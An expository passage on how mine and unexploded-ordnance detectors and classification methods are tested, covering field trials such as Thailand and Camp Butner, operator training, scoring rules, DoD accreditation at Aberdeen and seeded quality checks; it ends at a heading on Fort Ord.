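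Prepared lanes are especially good for tests that change one thing and hold the rest constant. Before the Husky went to Afghanistan, the institute needed to know whether nearby radio jammers would interfere with the vehicle's radar. It varied the distance between the jammer and the radar and found the separation at which detection was no worse than without a jammer. When the jammer followed behind, the vehicle's body shielded much of the radar. Commanders could use these results directly when arranging a convoy.

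### The AN/PSS-14 in Thailand

The AN/PSS-14 is a hand-held mine detector. Its metal detector finds an object, and its ground-penetrating radar helps the operator judge whether the object is large enough to be a mine. In *Handheld Standoff Mine Detection System (HSTAMIDS) Field Evaluation in Thailand*, Doheny, Burke and colleagues report a trial near the Cambodian border in late 2004. They worked for the Pentagon office and army laboratory that ran the demining research programme, so they had an interest in a good result, though representatives from four other countries took part in the trial.

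The testers buried 110 inert mines of 15 types in ten blind lanes, each 1 metre wide and 25 metres long. They buried all anti-personnel mines 5 cm deep and all anti-tank mines 10 cm deep to limit the number of variables. They added fragments of exploded mines as clutter, left the existing scrap in place, and let the ground settle for five weeks. An alarm counted as a detection if it fell within a mine's 15 cm halo.

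Two Thai deminers searched with the metal detector they used at work, and two experienced Americans used the AN/PSS-14. Five deminers from Thailand and Cambodia then searched with the AN/PSS-14 after a short course taught through interpreters. The AN/PSS-14 operators marked objects they judged to be mines with red chips and those they judged to be clutter with white chips, so the testers could score the operators with and without classification.

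| Operators and what counted | Probability of detection, all mines | Probability of detection, low-metal anti-tank mines | False-positive fraction, planted clutter | False alarms per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal detector, every chip | 76% | 29% | 82% | 1.02 |
| AN/PSS-14, experienced, every chip | 99.7% | 100% | 99% | 0.88 |
| AN/PSS-14, experienced, red chips only | 94% | 93% | 19% | 0.20 |
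| AN/PSS-14, trainees, every chip | 98% | 97% | 91% | 0.78 |
| AN/PSS-14, trainees, red chips only | 86% | 78% | 30% | 0.25 |

The experienced operators missed one mine in 440 encounters, and in that case a chip lay 2 cm outside the halo. Each group covered the same 110 mines four times, so if the correlation between passes were 0.5, the 440 encounters would be equivalent to about 176 independent trials. That would not change the ranking of the two detectors.

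The size of the gap depends on which mines the testers chose. The metal detector found 96% or more of every category except low-metal anti-tank mines, which accounted for about 100 of its roughly 108 misses. Those mines made up 31% of the targets. If they had made up 10%, the same detector and operators would have scored about 91% overall instead of 76%. The 76% score therefore applies to this mixture of mines, and a deminer would do better to look at the results for the category that matters locally.

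The testers also mapped the scrap and buried the mines away from it, to guard against chance hits. With false alarms as dense as the metal detector's, a chip would land within 15 cm of a mine 30 cm wide about a quarter of the time by chance.

Classification saved time but left mines in the ground. Thai records showed that deminers took 20 to 30 minutes to establish whether a signal came from a mine or a metal fragment. Using the 20-minute figure, Doheny and colleagues calculated that the experienced operators would save 254 hours compared with the metal detector. Most of the saving came from not digging up the objects that operators had marked with white chips as clutter. This avoided 623 needless holes, or about 208 hours of digging, but it also left behind about 25 mines that the detector had found. That is roughly eight hours saved per mine left in the ground, which no demining organisation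 would accept.

But the lanes held far more mines than real ground does. In one month of 2003, the local unit cleared 11,872 square metres and found seven mines and about 4,500 metal fragments. With the same error rates, classification on that ground would have saved about 1,150 hours and left an average of 0.4 mines behind.

### How much depends on the operator

A lane test of the AN/PSS-14 measures the detector and its operator together, because the detector is hard to use well. The operator must sweep the head at between 1 and 3.6 feet per second, keep it level and within two inches of the ground, and overlap each sweep with the last. After a metal signal, the operator traces its edges and then makes short radar sweeps over the centre. Sweeping too fast or too far can produce a radar signal over a piece of scrap.

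Schweitzer, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Optimization of Army-Navy/Portable Special Search (AN/PSS)-14 Operator Training*, cite an assessment of soldiers deployed with the detector, most of whom had developed poor technique after a month or more without using it. The soldiers found 73.6% of the targets before refresher training and 98.6% after it. This gain of 25 percentage points, with the same equipment, is about as large as the difference between the two kinds of detector in Thailand.

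The soldiers may have forgotten their training, but Schweitzer and colleagues suspected that some had never learned the skill properly. They followed 18 soldiers through the army's 40-hour course in Missouri. On average, the soldiers spent only 22% of those hours searching lanes. With practice, they became faster with the metal detector but hardly any faster with the radar. Some ignored the radar even in the final test.

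To pass, a soldier had to find all nine mines in a lane, and anyone who failed got a second attempt on another lane. Six of the 18 soldiers missed at least one mine on the first attempt. The test was weaker than it sounds, because a soldier who finds 90% of mines has a 62% chance of finding all nine in at least one of two attempts. There was also no limit on time or false alarms, and one soldier passed after putting down 63 chips to mark the nine mines.

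The scoring was poor as well. Instructors often judged by eye, from four to eight feet away, whether a chip was close enough to a mine, and in one filmed session they spent about four seconds on each chip. In three cases where soldiers protested, a careful check changed the score from a miss to a hit. Instructors who probed the soil to find a mine's exact position left marks that later soldiers could see. Some test lanes held 11 pieces of clutter and others as many as 36, so soldiers with the same certificate had passed tests of different difficulty. Scrap beside a low-metal mine made the mine harder to find, which the spacing in the Thai lanes had prevented.

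Eighteen soldiers are a small sample, though the researchers saw many of the same faults in other courses. Their findings suggest that the experienced operators' results in Thailand are an upper limit on what an army could expect. U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground's procedure accounts for this by using experts to show what a detector can do and newly trained novices to show what ordinary soldiers are likely to achieve with it. An army deciding whether to buy a detector needs both results, and should retest the novices after they have gone a few months without practice.

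### Tuning to a familiar site

Developers who return to the same test ground may learn the site as well as the task. The longest early series of trials took place at Jefferson Proving Ground in Indiana, where the army buried inert munitions on a 16-hectare site and invited companies to find them. The Naval Explosive Ordnance Disposal Technology Division's *UXO Technology Demonstration Program at Jefferson Proving Ground, Phase III* (1997) compares three rounds. In 1994 no company found more than two-thirds of the munitions, and most found under 40%. The best result in 1995 was 85%, and in 1996 several companies found more than 90%.

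Better equipment probably explains part of the rise in scores, since companies returning in 1995 had to document significant improvements to their systems. But the programme also gave companies data on the targets to help them improve. The army changed the layout for 1996, so companies couldn't rely on remembering where the targets were, but the soil and the old farm debris were the same. Companies could also choose the parts of the site that suited their equipment that year. Nobody can tell from the scores how much of the rise would have carried over to a new site.

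Progress in telling munitions from scrap was much slower. In 1996 the companies still averaged six false alarms for each munition they found. One firm, Sanford Cohen and Associates, reprocessed data from three others with its own software. It cut false alarms by about half for two of them, but detection fell from 93% to 76% for one and from 78% to 63% for the other. A stricter threshold could have had much the same effect. For the third, detection rose from 90% to 96% with slightly more false alarms.

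Some evidence suggests that results from prepared ground carry over to live ranges. Companies from the first round also searched five live ranges in different parts of the country, where the army had planted a small number of inert munitions. According to the Naval Explosive Ordnance Disposal Technology Division, the companies' detection results were similar to those in Indiana, and those that had done well there did well again. This supports using prepared sites to choose between systems. It is weaker evidence that the detection rates themselves carry over, because testers had also chosen and buried the targets on the live ranges.

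False alarm rates seem to carry over less well from test lanes to operations. Rosen reports that the Husky's radar had a higher false alarm rate on operations than in American tests, and that the institute was still looking for the cause. Testers can copy a captured mine, but they cannot reproduce all the rubbish, repairs and buried stones of a foreign road. Insurgents also change their designs, so a lane built with last year's bombs may lack current ones. Moving the targets between trials prevents developers from memorising a lane, but it still doesn't test the system on objects that the testers never thought to bury.

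## Blind trials on former firing ranges

In 2007 the Pentagon extended its tests of classification, the task of telling buried munitions from debris, from prepared sites to former firing ranges, where troops, farmers and exploding shells had left the scrap. Cazares, Ayers and Tuley (2017), in *Live-Site UXO Classification Demonstrations*, count 19 such trials up to 2017. In these trials, 22 organisations used 11 instruments and submitted 538 ranked lists of buried objects. Together, the trials are probably the largest public test of classification.

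In each trial, the organisers planted inert munitions among the existing scrap. The competing teams surveyed the ground and ranked the objects they detected without knowing where the planted ones were. Crews then dug up the detected objects, and the Institute for Defense Analyses compared each team's ranking with what the crews found.

The number of lists overstates the amount of evidence. Five sites supplied about 60% of them, and all the lists from one site rank much the same objects. The 95 lists from Camp Beale in California, for example, cannot show how a method would perform in different soil. The total also includes some lists that analysts made after learning the answers.

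### How advanced geophysical classification works

Advanced geophysical classification uses multi-coil electromagnetic sensors and libraries of known signatures to decide whether a buried metal object is a munition. An ordinary survey first locates the metal. A crew then places a multi-coil sensor over each spot for several seconds.

Like a hand-held metal detector, the sensor uses a changing magnetic field to drive electric currents through buried metal. It changes the field by abruptly cutting off the current in a transmitter coil. As the currents in the metal die away, they produce a weak magnetic field, and receiver coils record its strength at a series of moments called time gates. The currents last longer in thick steel than in thin or non-ferrous metal.

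The industry's standard sensor in 2010 was the EM61-MK2, a coil on a two-wheeled cart. It takes four readings at each position, the last 1.3 milliseconds after the current stops. *The UXO Classification Demonstration at Former Camp Butner, NC* (Cazares, Tuley and Ayers, 2011) compares it with two newer instruments. The MetalMapper has three transmitter coils at right angles and seven receivers that each measure the field in three directions, giving 63 readings at every time gate. TEMTADS is a two-metre square array of 25 transmitters and 25 receivers. It pulses the transmitters in turn and records on all the receivers, for 625 readings at each of 115 time gates, the last at 25 milliseconds.

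Software works backwards from these readings to the object. In the usual model, a compact piece of metal behaves like a small magnet whose strength and direction, m, depend on the field H that reaches it:

m = P × H

The polarizability, P, is a three-by-three matrix that describes how strongly the object responds in each direction. The software can separate P into the object's orientation and three values, β₁, β₂ and β₃, that describe its response along its own axes. Burying a shell deeper or tilting it changes the readings but leaves the β values the same.

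To find those values, the software starts with a rough estimate of the object's position, orientation and β values. It calculates the readings that object would produce, compares them with the measured ones, and adjusts the estimate until the match stops improving. Geophysicists call this inversion.

Larger β values indicate a larger object, and how quickly they fall from one time gate to the next indicates its metal and wall thickness. Their proportions indicate its shape, since a shell has one large value and two smaller, equal ones, while a jagged fragment usually has three different values.

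The older cart cannot measure the three values separately with much accuracy. It measures the field in only one direction, so the analyst has to combine readings from neighbouring passes, and small errors in the cart's position spoil the result. It measures the sum of the three values more accurately, and the sum doesn't depend on orientation, but it indicates only the object's size.

Analysts then compare the β curves with a library of curves from known munitions. In *ESTCP Pilot Program Classification Approaches in Munitions Response Camp Butner, North Carolina*, Andrews, Nelson and Kaye (2011) show TEMTADS curves for three buried 37 mm projectiles that are virtually indistinguishable from those of a projectile measured in air. Three other 37 mm projectiles gave curves that matched each other but differed slightly from the first set. These three projectiles lacked rotating bands, the soft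 metal rings that grip the inside of a gun barrel, so a good library needs curves for both versions.

Some teams use statistical classifiers or fixed rules instead of a library. In every case the analyst produces a ranked list with a dig threshold, and the crew leaves in the ground only the objects that the analyst confidently calls clutter.

### The ground at Camp Butner

Camp Butner in North Carolina trained infantry and artillery units during the Second World War. The organisers chose it for their 2010 trial because troops there had fired 37 mm projectiles, which are about the size of the fragments that larger shells leave behind. At the two earlier sites, analysts had separated munitions from scrap mainly by size.

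The scored area covered 4.4 acres. A contractor planted 160 inert munitions there: 110 projectiles of 37 mm, 26 of 105 mm, and 24 fuzes, nearly all of them replicas. The organisers left out 155 mm shells because they would have been too easy to classify. Digging later turned up 11 more 37 mm projectiles from the war, seven of which could still explode. In all, 171 of the 2,292 detected objects were targets of interest.

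Without the planted munitions, recognising all 11 wartime projectiles would have shown only that a classifier's detection rate was at least 76%, at 95% confidence. Recognising all 171 targets would raise that lower bound to 98.3%, if the trials were independent. The bound is lower for any one type of target. For example, recognising all 24 fuzes would show a rate of at least 88%.

Some of the 37 mm seeds were harder to classify than the wartime projectiles because they lay 35 cm down, while none of the wartime projectiles was deeper than 18 cm. But the seeds were also easier to isolate, because the planners kept each one at least 2.4 metres from any other metal that the initial survey had detected, on ground with several hundred detectable objects per acre. Andrews and colleagues, who helped to run the trial, called this spacing an artificial constraint and said that later trials would drop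 it.

The trial was also less blind than it could have been. NAEVA Geophysics, one of the competing firms, surveyed the area before and after the planting, so comparing its two maps would have pointed to the seeds. Its poor results with the older sensor suggest that it did not do this, but a stricter trial would have given the early survey to a non-competing firm. Of the 54 lists from Butner, 22 arrived after the organisers had released the ground truth. Those lists can help explain why a method failed, but they are not evidence of how it performs on unknown ground.

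### Finding the metal

NAEVA pulled the older cart across the site in lines half a metre apart. NAEVA set the detection threshold at the weakest signal it expected from a 37 mm projectile buried 30 cm deep in the least favourable position. The cart detected all 160 seeds. A second crew surveyed the same ground with the MetalMapper and missed two seeds, both 37 mm projectiles at 30 cm. The MetalMapper also produced more false alarms, with 819 per acre compared with 487 for the cart.

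The difference between 160 seeds and 158 is not statistically significant, but the trial's advisory group, mostly regulators and military engineers, said that two missed seeds would have troubled the people responsible for a real clearance. The MetalMapper crew had spaced its lines 0.75 metres apart, and a receiver on one of its two instruments worked only intermittently. Andrews and colleagues argued from test measurements that a MetalMapper should have detected both seeds easily, and they attributed the misses to how the crew had operated it. They may be right, but a landowner would be left with the same two projectiles whether the crew or the design was at fault.

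The analysts all worked from the cart's list of objects, so these two misses do not affect the classification scores. Crews also dug only at places on that list, so any wartime munition that the cart passed over without producing a signal would still be in the ground and would not be counted in any score.

### Telling munitions from fragments

The cart detected every seed but was little help in deciding which objects to leave in the ground. The difference between thick-walled munitions and thinner scrap often appears only several milliseconds after the current stops, by which time the cart has taken its last reading. NAEVA ranked the objects by how fast their signals decayed, but its threshold would have left six 37 mm projectiles behind. Sky Research, a firm that also develops classification methods, avoided 24% of the unnecessary digs but missed two munitions. Andrews and colleagues concluded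 that a crew relying on the cart would have to dig up about 90% of the clutter to recover every munition.

The newer sensors did far better when crews parked them over each object. Using TEMTADS data, Sky correctly labelled about 1,900 objects as clutter without missing a munition. Dartmouth College used a more complex model that does not treat each object as a simple magnet. The college's analyst asked for the identities of 75 objects to train the classifier. Using its results, a crew could then have recovered every remaining munition with only 41 unnecessary digs.

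According to Cazares and colleagues, the best analyses missed no munitions and cut unnecessary digs by 92% with the MetalMapper and 95% with TEMTADS. The list had about 2,120 harmless objects, so a 95% cut avoids roughly 2,014 digs and leaves 106. At the Defense Science Board's figure of $150 per hole, that saves about $300,000 on 4.4 acres, before subtracting the extra cost of the better survey.

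These were the best results from dozens of lists, and choosing the best increases the role of luck. If 32 unrelated classifiers each had a 98% chance of recognising any given munition, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would recognise all 171. But luck is a poor explanation for the Butner results, because most of the other analyses of data from the newer sensors were good too. In all but a handful, some threshold would have kept every munition and rejected more than half of the clutter. ESTCP, the Pentagon programme that sponsored the trials, called the results "nearly perfect", which is true of the best lists but not the average one.

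Andrews and colleagues estimated how much more land such results would allow crews to clear nationally. With a budget of $200 million a year and a cost of $25,000 per acre, crews that dug up everything could clear 8,000 acres a year. Rejecting 70% of the clutter would raise this to about 14,000 acres, and rejecting 90% to about 19,000. The gain is smaller than the cut in digging because the other costs of clearance remain, and the newer sensors make surveying more expensive.

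### Two objects under one sensor

Much of the remaining error came from objects lying close together. Butner had so much scrap that most stationary readings covered two or more pieces of metal. If the software models them as one piece, it blends their signals into an object that doesn't exist.

Object 1346 was a planted 37 mm projectile with a smaller piece of metal near it. Software that modeled the data as one object produced β curves nothing like a projectile's, and any classifier would have labeled the result clutter. Software that modeled the data as two objects recovered an acceptable match to a 37 mm projectile, along with a small irregular item. Sky had two-object software but mistakenly fed the one-object result into its classifier. It therefore ranked the projectile far down one of its lists, among the objects it was most confident were harmless. Checking the files before submission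 could have caught the error.

Blending can also cause false alarms. Object 13 had one large β value and two smaller, nearly equal ones, with a slow decay. Its curves were close to those of a 105 mm shell, but the crew dug up two shell fragments lying parallel to each other.

Analysts got good results for the first 98% of the munitions when they processed TEMTADS data with software designed for single objects, but the last four were hard to identify. They resolved the problem by rerunning the data with a later version that allowed for several objects. They already knew the answers by then, so the rerun shows only that the newer software could handle those four cases. Munitions beside other metal later caused failures in routine clearance as well.

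### Second passes and commercial firms

In a real clearance, analysts can keep learning from what is dug up. The Butner trial imitated this with a second pass. After a team submitted its list, the organisers revealed the identities of the objects it had said to dig. The team used this information to refine its classifier and reassess the objects it had planned to leave. It still did not know what those objects were, so the second pass was also a blind test of the most important decision, which was what to leave in the ground.

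Cazares and colleagues found that second passes improved classification and recommended offering them to every team in later trials. A second pass lets the analyst reconsider the threshold. If the last twenty objects above it all turn out to be scrap, the analyst has some reason to think the threshold was cautious enough, but if two are munitions, it should probably move. Andrews and colleagues report that the whole advisory group wanted this kind of review to be standard procedure, especially when a crew uncovers a type of munition nobody expected.

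The trial also tested whether ordinary clearance companies could use the method. Cazares and colleagues report that the commercial firms outperformed the more experienced organisations that had mentored them. They suggest that the mentors had divided their effort among too many different analyses. Andrews and colleagues report instead that, in the same trial, the developers of the methods generally rejected more clutter than the commercial analysts did, probably because the developers knew the software better.

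Both statements can be true, because the developers included Dartmouth, whose results were among the best, while the other comparison covers only firms and their own mentors. But the evidence for the commercial firms is limited. Only one, CH2M HILL, analysed data from the newer sensors during the blind phase. NAEVA analysed its MetalMapper data after the ground truth was public. Even then, it could not extract reliable values for nearly 350 objects, so a crew would have had to dig them up, and it missed one munition at the threshold it chose. With a different threshold, it could have rejected half of the clutter while keeping every munition, which is respectable for a firm's first attempt with the instrument.

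### Easier and harder sites

The organisers started in 2007 with an easy site, Camp Sibert in Alabama, which had flat ground and a single type of munition, a large 4.2-inch mortar round. Analysts routinely rejected well over half of the clutter while keeping all or nearly all of the mortar rounds. The scored area contained no live munitions, so these results depend entirely on the seeded rounds.

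The 2009 trial took place on a hillside at Camp San Luis Obispo in California. The organisers expected four types of munition, and the crews found three more. Using data from the older cart, one analyst set her threshold just past the last munition and correctly rejected more than 600 of the 1,250 clutter items. At Butner, analysts using the same sensor could safely reject only about a tenth of the clutter. The sensor worked better at San Luis Obispo mainly because the munitions there were larger than most of the scrap. Another analyst, who used the MetalMapper at San Luis Obispo, rejected nearly 1,000 items but set the threshold slightly too aggressively and missed a few munitions.

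Nearby metal also led analysts to miss munitions at San Luis Obispo. Nelson, Andrews and Kaye (2010), in *ESTCP Pilot Program Classification Approaches in Munitions Response San Luis Obispo, California*, give two examples of those commonly missed: a rocket warhead lying with a piece of barbed wire and a 60 mm mortar round among other debris.

The Butner trial left out several difficulties. None of the munitions there was bent, corroded or broken, and none was smaller than 37 mm. The site had good satellite reception and few trees. Later trials included some of these difficulties, with woodland at Camp Beale and 20 mm projectiles at the Southwestern Proving Ground in Arkansas.

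In their 2017 summary, Cazares and colleagues conclude that by 2011 most organisations at most sites could identify every munition while rejecting more than 70% of the clutter. They credit better instruments, software and quality control. Some sites were exceptions. At Fort Ord, the 2015 trial showed only that analysts could correctly classify large, shallow munitions. At a military reservation in Massachusetts, the method worked for large munitions that still contained explosive.

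### Thresholds chosen in hindsight

The scorers looked at two thresholds on each list. The analyst chose the first before the answers were known. The second, identified in hindsight, would have recovered every munition with the fewest unnecessary digs. A crew cannot use the second threshold in a real clearance because finding it requires digging up everything.

The hindsight threshold is still useful to researchers because it lets them judge a ranking separately from the decision about where to stop digging. For example, Sky also tried to classify the objects from the MetalMapper's moving survey. Its threshold would have left 19 munitions in the ground, but its ranking was reasonable, because a better threshold would have had every munition dug up and avoided 34% of the unnecessary digs. Under the trial's rules, an analysis could count as successful if it met both of these conditions, with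 at least 30% of the unnecessary digs avoided, at either the analyst's threshold or the hindsight one.

Putting both kinds of result on one chart causes problems. In the 2017 summary, Cazares and colleagues plot the share of clutter rejected at the analyst's threshold if the list kept every munition at that threshold. If the list missed any, they plot the hindsight figure with an open symbol. The table applies this rule to four analyses from Butner.

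| Analysis | Munitions missed at the analyst's threshold (of 171) | Clutter rejected at the hindsight threshold | Figure the rule would plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older cart, signal decay (NAEVA) | 6 | 14% | 14% |
| Older cart, peak signal (NAEVA) | 0 | 36% | 0% |
| Older cart, size and decay (Sky) | 2 | about 10% | about 10% |
| MetalMapper moving survey (Sky) | 19 | 34% | 34% |

If the rule ranked lists by their potential, the analysis that missed 19 munitions would have the second-best figure in the last column. Under the current rule, it has the best. The only analysis that missed nothing would appear at zero, because NAEVA's analyst did not trust the peak signal enough to leave anything in the ground. Her caution was sensible, because a large, deep object can give the same peak signal as a small, shallow one, and other studies have not reproduced the good hindsight result.

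Hindsight can also make the rejection rate look worse. With stationary MetalMapper readings, one of Sky's lists rejected 94% of the clutter at its own threshold but missed four 37 mm projectiles. The hindsight threshold would have rejected much less, because a crew would have had to keep digging until it found all four. A hindsight figure always omits the number of munitions that the analyst's own threshold would have left in the ground.

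The finding that most organisations could reject over 70% of the clutter therefore needs careful reading, because it describes what the rankings made possible, and the accompanying chart includes lists whose chosen thresholds missed munitions. The executive summary of the Butner report also gives figures of 92% and 95% without specifying the threshold. Someone deciding whether to leave objects in the ground should give most weight to the lists that kept every munition at a threshold chosen in advance.

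The Butner trial is sixteen years old, and the latest trials in the summary date from 2017. These trials led accredited contractors to use the method routinely. The contractors leave rejected objects in the ground and rely on planted seeds as the main direct check on the analyst's decisions.

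## Accreditation and planted targets in routine clearance

In routine clearance, crews leave most of the objects they reject as harmless in the ground, so nobody finds out what those objects were. The Pentagon therefore tests firms before they may do this work, and it has inert targets, called seeds, buried at their work sites.

The accreditation programme dates from April 2016. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Advanced Geophysical Classification*, the armed services have had to use accredited firms for classification since 2017. Two outside accreditation bodies assess the firms against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and extra military requirements. They audit each firm's quality system and observe the firm's practical test at Aberdeen Proving Ground. The department lists 16 accredited firms, including CH2M and a joint venture involving NAEVA,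 which both competed at Camp Butner.

In its quality requirements for classification firms, the Department of Defense (2026) treats a list of objects to dig as a formal statement of whether each object is a target of interest, just as an accredited laboratory might certify that a steel sample meets a specification.

### The half-acre test

The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup's *Geophysical Classification Organization Demonstration of Capabilities at Aberdeen Proving Ground Demonstration Site* (2025) sets out the practical test, which takes about a week. Aberdeen staff choose a half-acre plot in advance. The firm brings its own sensor, field crew and analysts, and receives a list of nine munition models to expect, from 37 mm projectiles to 105 mm shells. It must find 37 mm projectiles to a depth of 30 cm, and it may not dig.

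An assessor from the accreditation body watches the work. Data may move from the sensor to the analysts only on a removable drive that the assessor controls. The assessor also controls the analysts' computers until the test ends. The firm leaves all its data behind. These rules make it hard for a firm to send the data to a better analyst elsewhere or to study the plot before another attempt.

The firm gets no feedback during the test, so unlike Dartmouth's analyst at Camp Butner, it cannot train its classifier by asking what any of the objects are. The firm's quality-control geophysicist, who checks the others' work, learns the positions of two seeds, which are short pieces of standard steel pipe. If the firm doesn't mark one of these seeds for digging, that seed counts as a missed target.

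At the end, the firm submits a ranked list with a position and a decision for each object, 1 for dig and 0 for leave. Scoring software draws a circle with a radius of 0.25 metres around every position marked for digging and applies these rules:

- If the circle contains a target that no higher-ranked position has already found, the position is a true positive.
- If the circle contains no target, the position is one false positive, however many pieces of scrap lie inside.
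- If the circle contains a target that a higher-ranked position has already found, the position is also a false positive.
- If the circle contains a target just outside the test plot, the software ignores the position.
- Each target in the plot that no circle has caught is a false negative.

To pass, a firm must have no false negatives, and its false positives must not exceed 40% of the clutter items that staff planted, rounded down.

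Suppose a small plot holds five munitions and 12 pieces of planted clutter. Since 40% of 12 is 4.8, the firm may have up to four false positives. It submits this list:

| Rank | Decision | What lies within 0.25 m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dig | 105 mm shell | True positive |
| 2 | Dig | 81 mm mortar round | True positive |
| 3 | Dig | 37 mm projectile | True positive |
| 4 | Dig | The same 37 mm projectile | False positive |
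| 5 | Dig | Two pieces of scrap | False positive |
| 6 | Dig | Mortar round just outside the plot | Ignored |
| 7 | Dig | 60 mm mortar round | True positive |
| 8 | Dig | Nothing; another 37 mm projectile is 30 cm away | False positive |
| 9 | Leave | Scrap | Not counted |

The firm has three false positives, which is within the limit, but it fails because no circle contained the second 37 mm projectile. The error at rank 8 counts against it twice, as a false positive and as a miss. If the position had been 5 cm closer, the firm would have passed with five munitions and two false positives. On a real range, a crew digging at that spot might well have found the projectile anyway.

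The software counts only the dig decisions, so the order of the list does not affect the score. Unlike in the range trials, where a threshold found in hindsight could improve a list's result, the firm passes or fails on the threshold its own analyst chose.

The limit on false positives is generous compared with the results of those trials. A firm could make 20 needless digs among 50 pieces of planted clutter and still pass, while the best analyses at Camp Butner would have required digging up only 5% to 8% of the clutter.

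A firm that fails learns whether it had too many false positives or missed a target, and whether it missed the target because of poor detection, wrong classification or both. It does not learn how many targets it missed or where they were. It cannot rework its data, and it may try again only after the programme has approved its analysis of what went wrong and its plan to fix it. The procedure does not limit the number of attempts.

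### What a pass is worth

The procedure does not give the number of targets in the plot. If there are 20, a firm that marks them all for digging has shown with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 86%. The table gives the chance that firms with different detection rates would find all 20, assuming that each target is an independent trial and that a firm doesn't improve between attempts.

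| True detection rate | Chance of passing on one attempt | Chance of passing within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 12% | 23% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% |
| 99% | 82% | 97% |

The test is good at keeping out firms that perform poorly, but passing it does not show that a firm would miss fewer than one munition in a hundred. Many competent firms will also fail on their first attempt. Even the 86% figure is slightly too high, because one member of the team knows where two of the targets are.

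The result applies only to conditions like those at Aberdeen. The plot does not test for munitions smaller than 37 mm, and fuzes do not count as targets there, although they did at Camp Butner. The result also depends on the people who took the test. The Department of Defense requires firms to report changes in essential staff to their accreditation body. Each analyst must also demonstrate the necessary skills to a qualified colleague and show competence with new software versions. This internal test is less independent than the one at Aberdeen, but it covers everyone who does the work.

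### Simulated sites and new sensors

For later reassessments, a firm can take a simulated test instead of returning to Aberdeen. The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup's *Geophysical Classification Organization Demonstration of Capabilities* (2025) describes a two-day exercise at any convenient location. Software generates the data that a MetalMapper 2x2, a newer relative of the sensor used at Camp Butner, would collect on an imaginary half-acre site. The analysts pick out signals in the moving-survey data that might come from munitions and request stationary readings over each, with no penalty for requesting more. They then submit a ranked list. The scoring rules and pass mark are the same as at Aberdeen.

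Because the software generates a new site for each test, the assessor doesn't have to keep the data in the room. The firm also receives its full score, including the details that Aberdeen withholds. A firm that fails can therefore learn more from the simulated test than from the real one.

But nobody operates a sensor in the simulated test, so it could not reveal problems such as the wide line spacing and intermittent receiver at Camp Butner. The test also uses data from only one sensor model, which may not be the one the firm uses in the field.

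Simulated ground contains only the difficulties that its programmers included. The Department of Defense lists several that occur on real sites. The soil's response can vary over short distances, or change within an hour as dew dries. Small pieces of metal can contaminate the background reading that analysts subtract from their data. Radar, power lines and faulty electric fences add noise. These problems matter most for the smallest, deepest munitions, whose signal is already weak. The simulated test is a reasonable check that a firm's analysts have kept their skills, but a firm that relied on it for every reassessment could go years without repeating the field test.

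The DoD Environmental Data Quality Workgroup's *Advanced Geophysical Classification Validation of Sensor Capability at Aberdeen Proving Ground* (2025) describes a separate test for sensors, which uses the same scoring circle and allows no missed targets. The manufacturer gets a half-acre plot if the sensor makes a moving survey and then stops over each object, or a full acre if it does everything on the move. The limit on false positives is again 40% of the clutter, unless the manufacturer and the programme agree on another figure beforehand.

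Approval covers a particular version of the sensor. The manufacturer must keep a log of known faults. After any change to the hardware or its data-collection software, the manufacturer must submit evidence that the sensor performs as well as before. The programme can accept the evidence, ask for more or require a new test.

Analysis software also needs approval. It qualifies if the department has used it successfully in an ESTCP demonstration, or if its results are at least as good as those from such a demonstration. A SERDP-ESTCP project plans to supply standard data from a half-acre test plot at Aberdeen for checking new versions. Testing every version on the same data makes comparisons fair, but developers who use the data repeatedly may tune their software to that plot.

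### Checks during real work

Once a firm starts work on a range, its crew begins and ends each day of data collection at the instrument verification strip. ITRC's *QC and Documentation* describes this as a line of three or four buried objects near the work area, usually with empty ground beside it for measuring background noise. The crew compares the sensor's readings with a physical model's predictions, which can reveal a broken coil or a positioning error. But the crew knows what is buried there, so the strip doesn't test anyone's judgement. A fault that appears at noon may also go unnoticed until the evening check.

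Seeds in the work area test the whole process under ordinary conditions. The firm's quality-control geophysicist knows where the quality-control seeds are, but the field crew and analysts do not. If they miss one, the firm can find and correct the fault itself. Validation seeds provide a more independent check because the government, or someone working for it, buries them, and nobody at the firm knows their identity, position, depth or orientation.

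When a firm misses a validation seed, the Department of Defense requires its own project staff to first check whether they caused the error, for example by recording the wrong position. If they did, they discard the seed. Otherwise, the firm must immediately suspend the affected work across the whole project and notify its accreditation body within five business days.

The firm then carries out a root-cause analysis to find the fault that caused the miss. A seed might be missing from the dig list because the sensor never passed over it, the analyst chose too strict a threshold, or the library lacked a matching signature. The firm must work out whether the same fault could have affected its other projects, including finished ones, and warn those clients if so. Work resumes only after the client approves a plan to correct the fault and the workgroup overseeing the programme agrees to it.

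The cause of a failure also determines how much ground the firm has to search again. Lindsay's *QA Seeding Challenges Encountered on RSC Projects* describes how an Army Corps of Engineers team planned for this at Whiskey Flat, where teams of 15 to 20 people swept the surface with hand-held detectors. The project used 782 surface seeds, 318 of them for the government's checks. The planners divided the land into blocks 1,000 feet square, about 23 acres each and roughly a day's work, so that they could trace a failure to a limited area. A careless operator might affect only one block, while a wrong detector setting could affect every block searched since the setting changed.

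Seeds are useful only if the firm cannot find out where they are. The Department of Defense bans sharing blind seed information with unauthorized people. It also bars firms from hiding poor results by repeating a failed quality check, without correcting the cause, until it passes, by substituting an earlier day's strip readings, or by altering the time stamps on their data.

Accreditation bodies keep a database of each firm's missed validation seeds. Pooling these records across projects could show much more than the half-acre test. For example, two misses among 600 independent seeds would support a detection rate of about 99%. But the requirements do not oblige anyone to publish the results, so landowners and outside researchers may have to rely on the records of individual projects.

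Validation digs test the decision to leave an object behind. The analyst predicts the size or shape of selected objects that the firm has rejected, and a crew digs them up to check. Finding a munition would be a failure. Finding a thick steel bar where the analyst predicted a small, thin fragment is also a warning, because the same error could have hidden a shell. The project team is more likely to expose a bad threshold if it digs up the rejected objects that most resembled munitions, while a random sample lets it estimate how many munitions remain. Government overseers can also automate the selection, and *An Automated Tool for Performing Quality Assurance Oversight of Advanced Geophysical Classification* (Bancroft, 2022) describes software with a module for this.

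### The numbers from Fort Ord Unit 23

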